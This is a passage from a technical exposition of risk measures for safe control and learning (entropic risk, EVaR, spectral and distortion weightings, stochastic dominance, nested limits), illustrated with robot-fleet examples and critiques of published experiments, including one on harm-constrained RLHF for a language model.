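| θ | Risk of A | Risk of B | Mean plus θ/2 times variance, for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 18.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 54.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 17.0 | 95.4 | 50.5 |

The approximation is already poor for B at θ = 0.05. Smith and Chapman warn that the mean–variance interpretation is valid only under limited conditions. Outside those conditions, the measure combines infinitely many moments of the cost, so it is harder to interpret and θ is harder to set.

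The lower bound on the risk shows that making a disaster rarer reduces a policy's risk only slightly. If the worst case has probability p, the risk is at most ln(1/p)/θ below the worst-case cost. At θ = 0.05, that is 184 for a probability of one in 10,000 and 414 for one in a billion. Policy C, which has a cost of 10,000 in one run out of 10,000, therefore has a risk of about 9,816. If its failure became a one-in-a-billion event, the risk would still be about 9,586. When θ times the largest cost is this large, an entropic limit is close to a worst-case limit and likewise rejects almost any policy that could conceivably go badly wrong.

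### What the adversary does to each policy

Like other convex measures, the entropic measure is a worst expected cost minus a penalty, which here is 1/θ times the relative entropy between the adversary's distribution q and the model's distribution p:

$$\rho_\theta(Z) = \sup_{q}\left\{E_q[Z] - \frac{1}{\theta}\,E_q\!\left[\ln\frac{q}{p}\right]\right\}$$

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(θz) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

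For policy A at θ = 0.05, this raises the probability of failure from 5% to 12.5%. For B, it raises the probability from 1% to 60%. B's expected cost is then 60.0, and subtracting the penalty of 41.9 gives its entropic risk of 18.1. A limit on the entropic measure therefore allows for a much larger modelling error in the probability of a high-cost failure than in that of a low-cost one. As with CVaR, an outcome with zero probability under the model still has zero probability after the change.

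### A change of units changes the limit

The parameter θ is in units of one over cost, so its value has no meaning without the units of cost. Suppose one team records costs in dollars, another in tens of dollars and a third in dimes, and all three use θ = 0.05. The table converts each team's answer back to dollars.

| Unit of cost | B's loss as recorded | Risk of A, in dollars | Risk of B, in dollars |
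|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dollars | 10 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| One dollar | 100 | 1.65 | 18.1 |
| Ten cents | 1,000 | 14.0 | 90.8 |

With a budget of 10 dollars, the team that measures losses in tens of dollars accepts both policies, the team that uses dollars accepts only A, and the team that uses dimes rejects both, even though the policies are the same for all three.

If every cost is multiplied by k, θ must be divided by k to compensate. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) prove the rule behind this in *RASR* and call it positive quasi-homogeneity. They still regard the entropic measure as often impractical because its value depends on scale and its parameter is not comparable with the tail level of VaR or CVaR. A copied value of θ is therefore useless without its units. Learning software that rescales costs during training causes the same error, but it is harder to notice because θ stays fixed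 in the code while its effect changes.

### Fleets that fail together

Costs can also grow tenfold because exposure has grown, in which case θ should stay the same. Suppose an operator runs ten copies of B. If a shared software fault makes all of them fail in the same runs, the total cost is 1,000 with probability 1%. If they fail independently, the entropic risk of the total cost is the sum of the copies' entropic risks.

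| | Independent failures | Simultaneous failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 5% | 109 | 200 |
| Entropic risk at θ = 0.05 | 181 | 908 |

The team using dimes also gets 908 for a single copy of B, but there it is an error, because one robot can lose only 100 dollars. The fleet's 908 is the intended result, because the fleet really can lose 1,000 dollars at once. Dividing θ by ten to "correct" the fleet's risk would return it to 181 and erase the difference between independent and simultaneous failures. The designer has to distinguish a change of units from a larger loss, because the formula gives the same number for both.

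Even an unlikely shared fault can dominate the result. If it has a probability of only 0.1% and all other failures are independent, the risk of the ten robots is still about 862. A fixed risk limit of 200 for the whole fleet would allow ten robots that fail independently, but not ten with even this small chance of a shared fault. To apply such a limit, the operator has to know that the shared fault exists, and can't learn this from records of robots tested one at a time.

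The measure is less convincing for large fleets with independent failures, because pooling does not lower the entropic risk per machine. A thousand independent copies of B have an entropic risk of about 18,100. Their expected total cost is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 315. A total cost of 18,100 would require 181 failures, while the expected number is about ten. CVaR is more suitable for a regulator who wants to reward an operator for spreading risk across independent machines.

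### When the risk is infinite

The entropic measure is finite only if large costs become unlikely faster than exp(θz) grows. For an exponentially distributed cost with a mean of 10,

$$\rho_\theta(Z) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1 - 10\theta) \quad \text{for } \theta < 0.1$$

The risk is 13.9 at θ = 0.05, 25.6 at 0.09 and 46.5 at 0.099, but it is infinite from θ = 0.1 onwards. The values just below 0.1 are unremarkable, so a designer who tests only a few settings could miss how close they are to that threshold.

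Greater exposure has the same effect as a larger θ. If two robots share a fault and each has this exponential cost, their total risk is infinite at θ = 0.05, although each robot's risk alone is 13.9. McCloud (2026) finds the same kind of boundary in finance in *Model Risk Analysis for Entropic Hedging Strategies*. When a contract's price is a quadratic function of normally distributed factors, the formula for its entropic risk is valid only while the product of risk aversion and position size stays within a fixed interval.

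The entropic risk of a heavy-tailed cost is infinite for every positive θ. This is true of every Pareto distribution, even one with a finite mean and variance, and of the lognormal, whose moments are all finite. The small-θ formula is dangerous in these cases because it uses only the mean and variance, so it can give a reasonable-looking number when the true risk is infinite.

### Capping the cost

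A designer can make the risk finite by replacing Z with min(Z, M), so that no run counts for more than a cap M. The choice of cap may then matter more than the policy. Take a Pareto cost with P(Z > z) = (10/z)³ for z of at least 10, which has a mean of 15. At θ = 0.05, the entropic risk depends on the cap as follows:

| Cap | Entropic risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18.5 |
| 1,000 | 725 |
| 10,000 | 9,586 |

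With a cap of 100, this policy meets a budget of 25. With a cap of 1,000, it has 29 times the permitted risk.

A cap also hides how bad the worst runs are. Policy C has a mean loss of 1, but if its loss of 10,000 counts only as 100, its entropic risk at θ = 0.05 is 0.29, which is below the true mean even though the measure is meant to be cautious. Like VaR, the capped measure ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold, so a crash with a loss of a million counts the same as one with a loss of M.

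Sometimes a cap on the loss reflects a real bound. A battery can supply only so much energy, and the cost of replacing a machine may limit what its owner can lose by wrecking it. In such cases the cap is part of the model of harm. If the cap serves only to keep the arithmetic finite, the designer should at least set a separate limit on the probability that the loss exceeds M.

### Breakdown in control

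Control engineers encountered infinite entropic risk early because they often combine quadratic costs with normally distributed disturbances. The square of a normal variable has a roughly exponential tail, so the risk can be finite at one θ and infinite at a larger one. Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, calls this by its standard name, "neurotic breakdown", and summarises Whittle's explanation. Whittle treated control as a game in which the planner chooses actions and nature chooses disturbances to raise the cost, subject to a penalty for implausible disturbances.

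A one-step example shows how breakdown happens. A robot is a distance x from its path and makes a correction u. A disturbance w, with mean zero and variance s², then pushes it. The cost is u² + (x + u + w)², and nature chooses w to maximise

$$u^2 + (x+u+w)^2 - \frac{w^2}{2\theta s^2}$$

While 2θs² is below 1, the penalty grows faster than the cost, so nature has a best disturbance. The robot's best reply is

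$$u = -\frac{x}{2 - 2\theta s^2}$$

With s = 1, the robot corrects half of its error when θ is close to zero, two thirds at θ = 0.25 and 91% at θ = 0.45. Once θ reaches 0.5, the penalty no longer outgrows the cost, and the risk is infinite whatever correction the robot makes.

The same condition applies to systems with many variables. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) requires the matrix I − 2θΛ^(1/2)ΣΛ^(1/2) to be positive definite, where Σ is the covariance of the disturbances and Λ sets the penalty on errors in the next state. The highest usable θ therefore depends on the noise and the penalty, so a value that worked on a test track may leave the control problem without a solution in stronger wind.

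Performance can deteriorate before breakdown. In simulations from *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021), raising θ at first kept the system closer to its target but took more control effort. Beyond θ = 0.006, in that problem's units, both the deviation from the target and the effort increased, so a larger θ is not always safer, even by the cost that the designer chose. Near the breakdown point, the controller was acting as if random noise were chosen to oppose it. The method can work well away from that point. Moehle's own controller, which extends Whittle's game to other costs and disturbances, managed a battery with uncertain demand and reduced the risk of very bad outcomes with almost no effect on average performance.

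### Numerical instability in learning

Even when the risk is finite, its exponentials can be too large for a computer to represent. Double-precision numbers overflow once the exponent passes about 709, so at θ = 0.05 a single cost of 15,000 is too large. When all the costs are known, subtracting the largest from each one before taking exponentials and adding it back to the answer prevents overflow without changing the result, because the measure is translation invariant. Shifting the costs upward makes overflow more likely. Smith and Chapman found that the common practice of first converting all costs to non-negative numbers reduced the range of θ that their algorithm could handle.

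Many entropic actor-critic methods train the critic, the neural network that predicts the consequences of actions, to output the exponentiated total loss. This avoids the bias that comes from taking the logarithm of a sample average, but it makes learning harder because the network's outputs differ by many orders of magnitude and the updates to its weights vary just as widely.

*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) demonstrated this on CartPole, a simple task in which the learner earns a point for every step it keeps a pole upright. Because the task uses rewards, negative values of the paper's parameter β were risk-averse. The critic's predictions and updates shrank almost to zero when β was −1 or −0.1, and exploded when it was 0.1 or 1. The learner found the optimal policy at only one of the four settings. When safety costs and θ are both positive, the danger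 is that the predictions and updates explode.

To fix this, Granados and Pacheco have the critic predict the exponent instead of the exponential, so its outputs stay at an ordinary size. The update still contains a factor of the form eˣ(eˣ − eʸ), where x is the predicted exponent and y is its target. They split this factor into a part that always lies between −1 and 1 and a single large exponential, which they shrink by subtracting a constant from its exponent. They also clip the update. With these changes, the learner found the optimal policy at all four settings.

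CartPole's dynamics are deterministic, so this test measures stability but not caution. Granados and Pacheco also report policies that avoided risk and earned high returns on harder simulated tasks with added hazards. Clipping may reduce safety by making the learner respond less to the runs with the highest losses than the measure requires, since those runs produce the largest updates under an exponential weighting. The preprint of *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* acknowledges that the exponential may remain unstable in some settings and that the user still has to tune the parameter for each task.

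### EVaR chooses θ for the designer

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced, replaces θ with a tail level α. It starts from the Chernoff bound, which holds for any cost a and any θ > 0:

$$P(Z \ge a) \le E[\exp(\theta(Z-a))] = \exp\left(\theta(\rho_\theta(Z) - a)\right)$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for a gives a cost that Z reaches with probability at most α. Every θ gives a different cost, and EVaR is the lowest of them:

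$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf_{\theta>0}\left\{\rho_\theta(Z) + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\theta}\right\}$$

For policy B at α = 5%, θ = 0.05 gives 18.1 + 59.9 = 78.0. The sum is smallest at θ ≈ 0.058, where it is 76.8. Recording B's loss as 1,000 instead of 100 divides the best θ by ten and multiplies EVaR by ten, so the problem with units disappears.

EVaR is coherent, and Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, express it as the worst expected cost over all distributions whose relative entropy from the model is at most ln(1/α), which is about 3 at the 5% level. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the costs. Instead of a fixed limit, the entropic measure subtracts a penalty from the expected cost that grows with the relative entropy.

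A limit on EVaR implies the same limit on CVaR and VaR at the same α. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) goes further and calls EVaR a good approximation to both. For rare failures it is not:

| At α = 5% | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| EVaR | 20 | 77 | 3,982 |

The gap is useful if the designer wants a limit that responds to rare catastrophes without using a very small α. It is a disadvantage if the aim is only to keep the probability of failure at or below 5%, since all three policies already do that.

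The drawback of removing the dependence on scale is that a budget that grows with the fleet allows a fleet of any size, even if all the robots fail together. Ten copies of B that fail together have an EVaR of 768, exactly ten times that of one. If they fail independently, the EVaR is about 158, so EVaR still distinguishes shared faults from independent ones. However, EVaR is not a spectral measure, because it fails comonotone additivity. For example, if one event makes A fail and, in a fifth of those cases, makes B fail too, the EVaR of the pair at α = 5% is less than the sum of the separate EVaRs, although neither robot offsets the other's losses. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, identifies the best comonotone measure that never exceeds EVaR.

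EVaR also needs a light enough tail, but its condition is less strict. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) notes that E[exp(θZ)] has to be finite only for θ in some interval above zero. EVaR is therefore finite for an exponential cost with a mean of 10, even though the entropic measure is infinite for θ ≥ 0.1. For a heavy-tailed cost, E[exp(θZ)] is infinite for every θ above zero, so EVaR is infinite too.

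Pichler and Schlotter study a family of risk measures, indexed by an order p, that runs from CVaR at p = 1 to EVaR as p goes to infinity. For p > 1, the measure is finite whenever the p-th moment of the cost is finite. The next table compares the exponential cost with the Pareto cost from the example of caps, both at α = 5%.

| Measure | Exponential, mean 10 | Pareto, mean 15 |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | 30.0 | 27.1 |
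| CVaR | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| Order 2 | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| EVaR | 57.4 | infinite |

VaR ranks the Pareto cost as slightly safer, and CVaR is nearly the same for both costs. The order-2 measure rates the Pareto cost as clearly worse and still gives a number a designer can compare with a budget. It never exceeds the Cantelli expression for the same cost and, unlike that expression, it is monotone.

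## Weighting the tail by severity with spectral and distortion measures

CVaR gives every outcome in the tail the same weight. The entropic measure gives worse outcomes more weight, but its weights depend on the units of cost. Spectral measures can also give worse outcomes more weight, but they assign weights by rank, so changing the units does not change the weights. Every spectral measure satisfies the six axioms, so the designer only has to choose the weight curve φ(v).

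The examples again use three policies, each with a mean cost of 1. Policy A has a cost of 20 in 5% of runs, B has a cost of 100 in 1%, and C has a cost of 10,000 in 0.01%. The cost is zero in all other runs.

### From weights on costs to distorted probabilities

A distortion measure leaves the costs as they are and changes the probabilities. The mean of a cost that is never negative equals the area under its exceedance probabilities:

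$$E[Z] = \int_0^{\infty} P(Z > z)\,dz$$

A distortion measure applies a function g to each of these probabilities before adding them up:

$$\rho_g(Z) = \int_0^{\infty} g\big(P(Z > z)\big)\,dz$$

The distortion function g is non-decreasing, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. If g(0.01) = 0.1, the measure treats a 1% chance of exceeding some cost as a 10% chance.

If a policy has cost c with probability p and zero cost otherwise, the exceedance probability is p for 0 ≤ z < c and zero for z ≥ c, so the risk is c·g(p). With g(s) = √s, policy A has a risk of 20 × √0.05, or about 4.5, and policy B has a risk of 100 × √0.01 = 10.

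If g is concave, meaning that its slope never rises as s grows, the distortion measure is also a spectral measure. The slope of g gives the weights:

$$\varphi(v) = g'(1-v)$$

The worst outcomes have v close to 1, so s = 1 − v is close to zero, where a concave g is steepest. The weights therefore never fall as outcomes get worse, as a spectral measure requires. For CVaR, g(s) = min(s/α, 1), which rises linearly until s = α and is flat after that.

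VaR is also a distortion measure, but its g is not concave. This function is 0 up to s = α and 1 beyond, which puts all the weight on a single quantile and none on worse outcomes.

Some authors reserve the name "distortion risk measure" for the coherent case, in which g is concave. Here it covers any g, including the one for VaR. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the terms differently. It calls the Wang measure, a standard choice in insurance, a distortion measure but not a spectral one, because its weight grows to infinity at the worst outcome.

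### Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs

Suppose that φ is a staircase. It starts at a height φ(0) and rises by h₁, h₂ and so on, with step j covering the worst share α_j of outcomes. The ground floor contributes φ(0) times the mean. Step j adds a constant weight h_j over the worst share α_j, and the average over that share is CVaR, so the step contributes h_jα_j times the CVaR at level α_j. Adding these up gives

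$$\rho_\varphi(Z) = \varphi(0)\,E[Z] + \sum_j h_j\alpha_j\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_j}(Z)$$

The coefficients are nonnegative, and they add up to 1 because the weights φ integrate to 1. A smooth curve is the limit of finer and finer staircases, so every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs, counting the mean as CVaR at 100%.

For example, an equal mixture of CVaR at 5% and CVaR at 1% weights the best 95% of outcomes by 0, the next 4% by 10, and the worst 1% by 60. Policy A has a CVaR of 20 at both levels, so its risk is 20. Policy B has a CVaR of 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%, so its risk is 60.

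A distortion function is often easier to judge when written as a mixture of CVaRs. The mixture for √s puts half of its weight on the plain mean and only about 11% on CVaRs at levels of 5% or below, even though the function looks steep because it turns a chance of one in 10,000 into one in 100. A safety board might reasonably find this weighting too lax.

### Four curves compared

The exponential weighting uses φ(v) = k·exp(−k(1 − v))/(1 − exp(−k)), so the weights grow exponentially with the rank of an outcome. It is easy to confuse with the entropic measure, whose weights grow exponentially with the size of the cost. The Wang weighting uses g(s) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + λ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability to a position on the normal curve, shifts that position by λ, and converts the result back to a probability.

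| Weighting | Largest weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 5% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Half CVaR at 5%, half at 1% | 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Exponential, k = 25 | 25 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 25.0 |
| g(s) = √s | none | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Wang, λ = 2 | none | 12.8 | 37.2 | 428 |

The exponential and Wang weightings give A a similar risk but differ by a factor of 17 on C, because the exponential weighting has a largest weight and the Wang weighting doesn't. If no outcome has a weight above w, the risk of a non-negative cost is at most w times its mean. C's mean is 1, so its risk under the exponential weighting with k = 25 cannot exceed 25, and it would stay there even if the failure became ten times rarer and ten times as costly. The same dilution affects CVaR, whose largest weight is 1/α. Mixing in CVaR at 1% separates B from A but cannot separate C from B. A designer worried about very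 rare catastrophes needs either a component at a very small tail level or a curve with no largest weight.

### Weights derived from utility functions

One way to choose the curve is to derive it from a utility function that describes how averse someone is to risk. Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, tried this with two common utility functions. Exponential utility gave the exponential weights above, which behaved sensibly: for a standard normal cost, the risk rose from 0.28 at k = 1 to 1.08 at k = 5 and 1.95 at k = 25. As k goes to zero, the measure approaches the mean, as it should for someone with hardly any aversion to risk, although they criticized it for this.

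Power utility gave odder results, because the measured risk can fall as aversion to risk rises. Its parameter γ is larger for people who are more averse to risk, and for γ below 1 Dowd and colleagues used weights equivalent to g(s) = s^γ. The square root is the case γ = 0.5. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers A's risk from 4.5 to 1.3 and B's from 10 to 1.6, and the measure approaches the mean as γ approaches 1. Above 1 the formula no longer gives valid weights, so they switched to φ(v) = γv^(γ−1), under which the risk in their examples rises with γ.

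Part of Dowd and colleagues' case against these measures was wrong: they reported that the risk rises with γ, peaks, and then falls. Wächter and Mazzoni (2010), in *Consistent Modeling of Risk Averse Behavior with Spectral Risk Measures*, solved one of the examples exactly. For a cost spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk is 1/(1 + γ), which always falls as γ rises. At γ = 0.1 the risk is 0.909, but Dowd and colleagues got 0.514. Their calculation divided the distribution into 10,000 slices and probably missed the last one, which holds about 40% of the weight at γ = 0.1. Anyone who programs a steep weighting can make the same mistake, which makes the system look safer than it is.

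Adding a constant to every cost raises the risk by the same amount at every γ, because the weights always integrate to 1. Wächter and Mazzoni showed this, refuting another claim by Dowd and colleagues, that the constant could reverse the effect of γ on the risk.

A utility function and a set of weights of the same mathematical type still need not express the same attitude to risk. Wächter and Mazzoni suggest starting from the dual theory of choice, in which a cautious person distorts probabilities but values money at face value. The distortion function g then describes the person's attitude to risk directly, without translating from a utility function.

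Even then, a steeper curve doesn't always mean more caution. The usual index of spectral risk aversion measures how fast the weights change relative to their height. Brandtner and Kürsten (2015), in *Decision making with Expected Shortfall and spectral risk measures*, found that this index is not a consistent measure of risk aversion in the standard economic sense. An earlier version, *Decision making with Conditional Value-at-Risk and spectral risk measures*, reports that, as a consequence, a person with a higher index may be willing to pay less for insurance. A designer is therefore better off testing a proposed curve on a few concrete policies, as in the table, than relying on the name or value of its parameter.

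### What a spectral limit leaves open

Suppose a regulator sets a spectral risk limit of 50. Policies B and C fail under the equal mixture, only C fails under √s, and all three policies pass under the exponential weighting with k = 25. The result depends on the weighting curve, and choosing the curve is a value judgement. In the equal mixture, a unit of cost in the worst 1% of outcomes counts six times as much as a unit in the next 4%. Whoever chooses that curve should have to justify the factor of six, particularly if the costs already reflect how bad each kind of harm is.

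When a single number summarizes the tail, an improvement in a milder part can also offset a deterioration in a worse part. Take a policy D that costs 60 in 5% of runs and nothing otherwise. Its CVaR is 60 at both 5% and 1%, so its risk under the equal mixture is 60, the same as B's. An operator who replaces D with B cuts the average cost of the worst 5% of runs from 60 to 20 but raises the average cost of the worst 1% from 60 to 100. If a cost of 100 means a death, the limit has allowed a trade that the regulator may not have intended.

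Steep weights can also need lighter tails. For a Pareto cost with P(Z > z) = (m/z)^a from m upwards, the square root gives

$$\rho(Z) = m + \int_m^{\infty}\left(\frac{m}{z}\right)^{a/2}dz = \frac{a}{a-2}\,m \quad \text{for } a > 2$$

With m = 10 and a = 3, the risk is 30, twice the mean. With a = 2 or less, it is infinite, although the mean and CVaR are finite for every a above 1. The Wang weights also grow without limit, but slowly enough that the risk of a Pareto cost is finite whenever its mean is finite.

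### A separate ceiling at every tail level

Limiting CVaR at several levels, as Krokhmal and colleagues suggested, stops one part of the tail from paying for another. Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2021), in *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, turn such a list of limits into one risk measure. The designer sets a ceiling c(α) on CVaR at each tail level, which may rise as α shrinks, and the measure is the largest excess over any ceiling:

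$$\rho(Z) = \sup_{\alpha}\left\{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) - c(\alpha)\right\}$$

The result is at most zero exactly when CVaR is within its ceiling at every level. If the result is positive, every cost would have to fall by that amount for the policy to comply.

With ceilings of 25 at the 5% level and 150 at the 0.1% level, A and B both have an adjusted value of −5, because both are closer to the 5% ceiling. C's adjusted value is 850, because its CVaR at the 0.1% level is 1,000.

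Burzoni and colleagues illustrate the idea with two normally distributed losses. One has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.125, the other a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. CVaR at 1% is about 1.33 for both. Adding a ceiling at 0.25% that is only 0.1 higher than the one at 1% raises the adjusted value to 1.45 for the wide loss but leaves it at 1.33 for the narrow one.

The measure is convex, but it is coherent only if it reduces to a single CVaR. The ceilings stay fixed as exposure grows, so doubling every cost can more than double the adjusted value, which is an advantage for a fleet that might fail all at once.

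Setting the ceilings still takes judgement, but the judgement is more visible than in choosing a curve. Burzoni and colleagues suggest that a financial regulator could keep its existing CVaR limit and add ceilings for one-in-100, one-in-1,000 and one-in-100,000 events, each set as a fraction of the firm's capital. A firm with a well-controlled extreme tail might then deserve a looser limit at the ordinary level. They also describe Loss VaR, which limits the probability of exceeding each size of loss. This extends separate chance constraints for scrapes and injuries to a continuous range of severities.

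On daily returns of the S&P 500 and NASDAQ indices from 1999 to 2020, a version with ceilings at 5% and 1% gave about the same values as plain CVaR in most periods, but visibly higher values around the dot-com crash, in 2008 and in early 2020.

*Risk Measures Based on Target Risk Profiles* (Alexander, Laudagé and Sass, 2025) extends the approach to other families of measures and reports two practical problems from a study of the S&P 500. Stepped ceilings made the measure react to small changes in the data, and regularly recalculating the ceilings from recent data could make the measure understate a crisis. A robot operator who resets the ceilings each month using the previous month's fleet data would have the same problem, because a gradual decline in safety would loosen the limit.

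### Stochastic dominance covers every curve at once

If nobody can agree on a curve, it may be possible to avoid choosing one. Take a benchmark cost L, such as the cost distribution of a system already in service, and use its CVaR at each level as the ceiling. A policy then passes only if

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) \quad \text{for every } \alpha$$

Burzoni and colleagues point out that this is second-order stochastic dominance, a standard way in economics to compare uncertain outcomes. Because every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs, a policy that passes has no more risk than the benchmark under any spectral measure. The same is true of the entropic measure at every θ, because dominance also implies that the average of any increasing convex function of the cost is no higher under the policy than under the benchmark.

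At every tail level, A's CVaR is no higher than B's, and B's is no higher than C's. No choice of spectral weights can therefore make B look safer than A. The weights change only the size of the gap between them. An operator who wants to reject A because it fails five times as often has to use a chance constraint or VaR.

First-order dominance is stricter. It requires every quantile of the policy's cost to be no higher than the matching quantile of the benchmark's, which guarantees that the policy is no riskier than the benchmark under any distortion measure, including VaR. Neither A nor B dominates the other in this sense, because A has the higher 0.97-quantile (20 versus 0) and B has the higher 0.995-quantile (100 versus 20).

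Both kinds of dominance leave some pairs unranked, such as B and D, because D is worse than B at the 5% level but better at 1%. Dominance can also be as restrictive as a worst-case limit. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the largest possible cost, so a new system fails to dominate the benchmark if it has even a one-in-a-billion chance of a cost higher than any the benchmark could incur, even if it is much safer in every other way.

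### Training robots under spectral limits

Kim and colleagues built a learning algorithm for spectral constraints from the staircase form of φ. Each step is a CVaR, and each CVaR has its own reserve in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, so

$$\rho_\varphi(Z) = \varphi(0)E[Z] + \min_{\eta}\sum_j h_j\left(\alpha_j\eta_j + E[(Z-\eta_j)_+]\right)$$

Once the reserves η_j are fixed, the constraint is an ordinary limit on an expected value. The algorithm trains a policy for many sets of reserves and gradually shifts its search towards the sets whose policies earn the most reward within the limits. Kim and colleagues prove that this converges to the best policy when there are finitely many states, actions and candidate reserves. They believed this was the first such guarantee for these constraints, as earlier methods guaranteed only a local optimum.

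The experiments used neural networks and continuous control, which the theorem doesn't cover. They included four Safety Gymnasium tasks and two walking robots, a biped and a quadruped, with separate costs for tilting, sinking too low and mistiming footsteps. The main comparison tested the new method against five baselines, with five random seeds each, and all the methods limited CVaR over the worst 25% of outcomes. The new method earned the highest reward on every task among the methods that stayed within the cost thresholds. One baseline, a version of WCSAC with a quantile critic, earned more on the Safety Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the threshold of 0.025 per step. The learning curves plot average cost per step, so they don't directly show that the tail was within its limit.

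Kim and colleagues also compared the curves on one navigation task, training policies under CVaR, power and Wang weightings, each at three strengths. Stronger settings lowered both cost and reward. They then chose settings with similar average costs and ran the trained policies for 500 episodes. The policy limited by CVaR had the widest gap between its median and its 99th percentile, as expected from weights that are flat across the tail. The evidence is modest because only five of the 500 episodes lie above the 99th percentile and the experiment covers a single task.

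The test of Wang weights was also weaker than it looks, because the algorithm replaced the smooth curve with five steps. For λ = 1, the true Wang risks of A, B and C are 5.2, 9.2 and 32.7. The five-step version has a largest weight of 5.5 and gives 4.5, 5.5 and 5.5, so it loses the response to rare catastrophes that might lead a designer to choose Wang weights. Kim and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using steps, but the bound is proportional to the largest weight of the original curve, which is infinite for Wang weights.

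### Dominance constraints for a language model

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, adds a second model that scores how harmful each answer is and limits the mean of that score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the mean with a constraint based on first-order dominance. Their method, RAD, compares the quantiles of the harm score with those of a reference model and requires a minimum total improvement κ:

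$$\int_0^1 w(v)\left(F^{-1}_{\text{ref}}(v) - F^{-1}_{\text{new}}(v)\right)_+ dv \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The weights w(v) can follow any spectral curve, or concentrate around one quantile to imitate VaR.

This constraint sets a floor on improvements but does not enforce dominance, because the bracket counts only the quantiles that got better. Suppose the reference always scores 0, and a new model scores −12 in 90% of answers and 100 in the rest. With equal weights, the total improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets a floor of 10, although the worst tenth of answers became far more harmful. The new model's mean is −0.8, so a limit of −10 on the mean would have rejected it. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the floor lowers the matching spectral risk by at least κ when no quantile gets worse. They expect the worsened quantiles to disappear as training converges, but the constraint doesn't require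 it.

The experiments tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with κ = 10, a matching mean limit of −10 for Safe RLHF, and three random seeds. The reference model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, gave safe answers to 55% of the test prompts, and the model trained with Safe RLHF did so for 93%. In a separate test on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful, and some comparisons were ties.

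| RAD weighting | Safe answers | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Five of the seven weightings produced more safe answers than Safe RLHF, so the claim that RAD models do so consistently is too strong. The model that scored the answers also supplied the harm scores in training, which favours any method that learns to exploit that model's errors. On HarmBench, which is the better test, the power and exponential weightings clearly beat Safe RLHF, but the lead for CVaR is within the variation across seeds.

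RAD and Safe RLHF also use different learning algorithms, so the uniform version of RAD is a useful control. The uniform version did about as well as Safe RLHF on both tests, which suggests that the gains came from weighting the tail, not from changing the algorithm or using dominance.

The clearest sign that the weights matter is in the harm scores. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had a lower average harm score over its worst tenth of answers but a higher mean overall, and both differences were several times larger than the variation across seeds. The CVaR, VaR and linear versions were all less helpful than Safe RLHF. The linear and VaR versions did not reliably improve even the measures they were trained on.

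The row for Wang is not good evidence about Wang weights. Chittepu and colleagues print a formula with the shape of a distortion function, but the weights should be that function's slope. With their λ = 0.7 and the weights rescaled to integrate to 1, no quantile gets more than about 1.45 times the average weight, so the curve is closer to uniform than to Wang's.

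## Applying the limit over a sequence of decisions

A robot makes many decisions during a run and learns more as it goes. A static limit applies the risk measure once, to the total cost of the run as it looks at the start. A nested limit applies the measure again at every step, to the cost of the next step plus the risk of everything after it. If the steps cost Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_N and ρ_k is the measure computed with what the robot knows at step k, the two quantities are

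$$\rho(Z_0 + Z_1 + \dots + Z_N) \quad\text{and}\quad Z_0 + \rho_0\big(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2 + \dots + \rho_{N-1}(Z_N))\big)$$

The two are equal for the mean, because an average of averages is the overall average. They differ for most other measures, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more.

### A plan that fails at the start and passes everywhere else

The main argument for nesting is time consistency. Suppose two plans have the same costs up to some step, and from then on the first plan is no riskier than the second in any state the robot might have reached. Time consistency requires the first plan to be no riskier at every earlier step.

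Majumdar and Pavone use a two-stage scenario tree, based on one by Artzner et al., to show that static CVaR violates time consistency. The tail level is 2/3, and a plan is acceptable if its CVaR is at most zero. The tree's only plan is acceptable in both states that can follow the first step, but unacceptable at the start.

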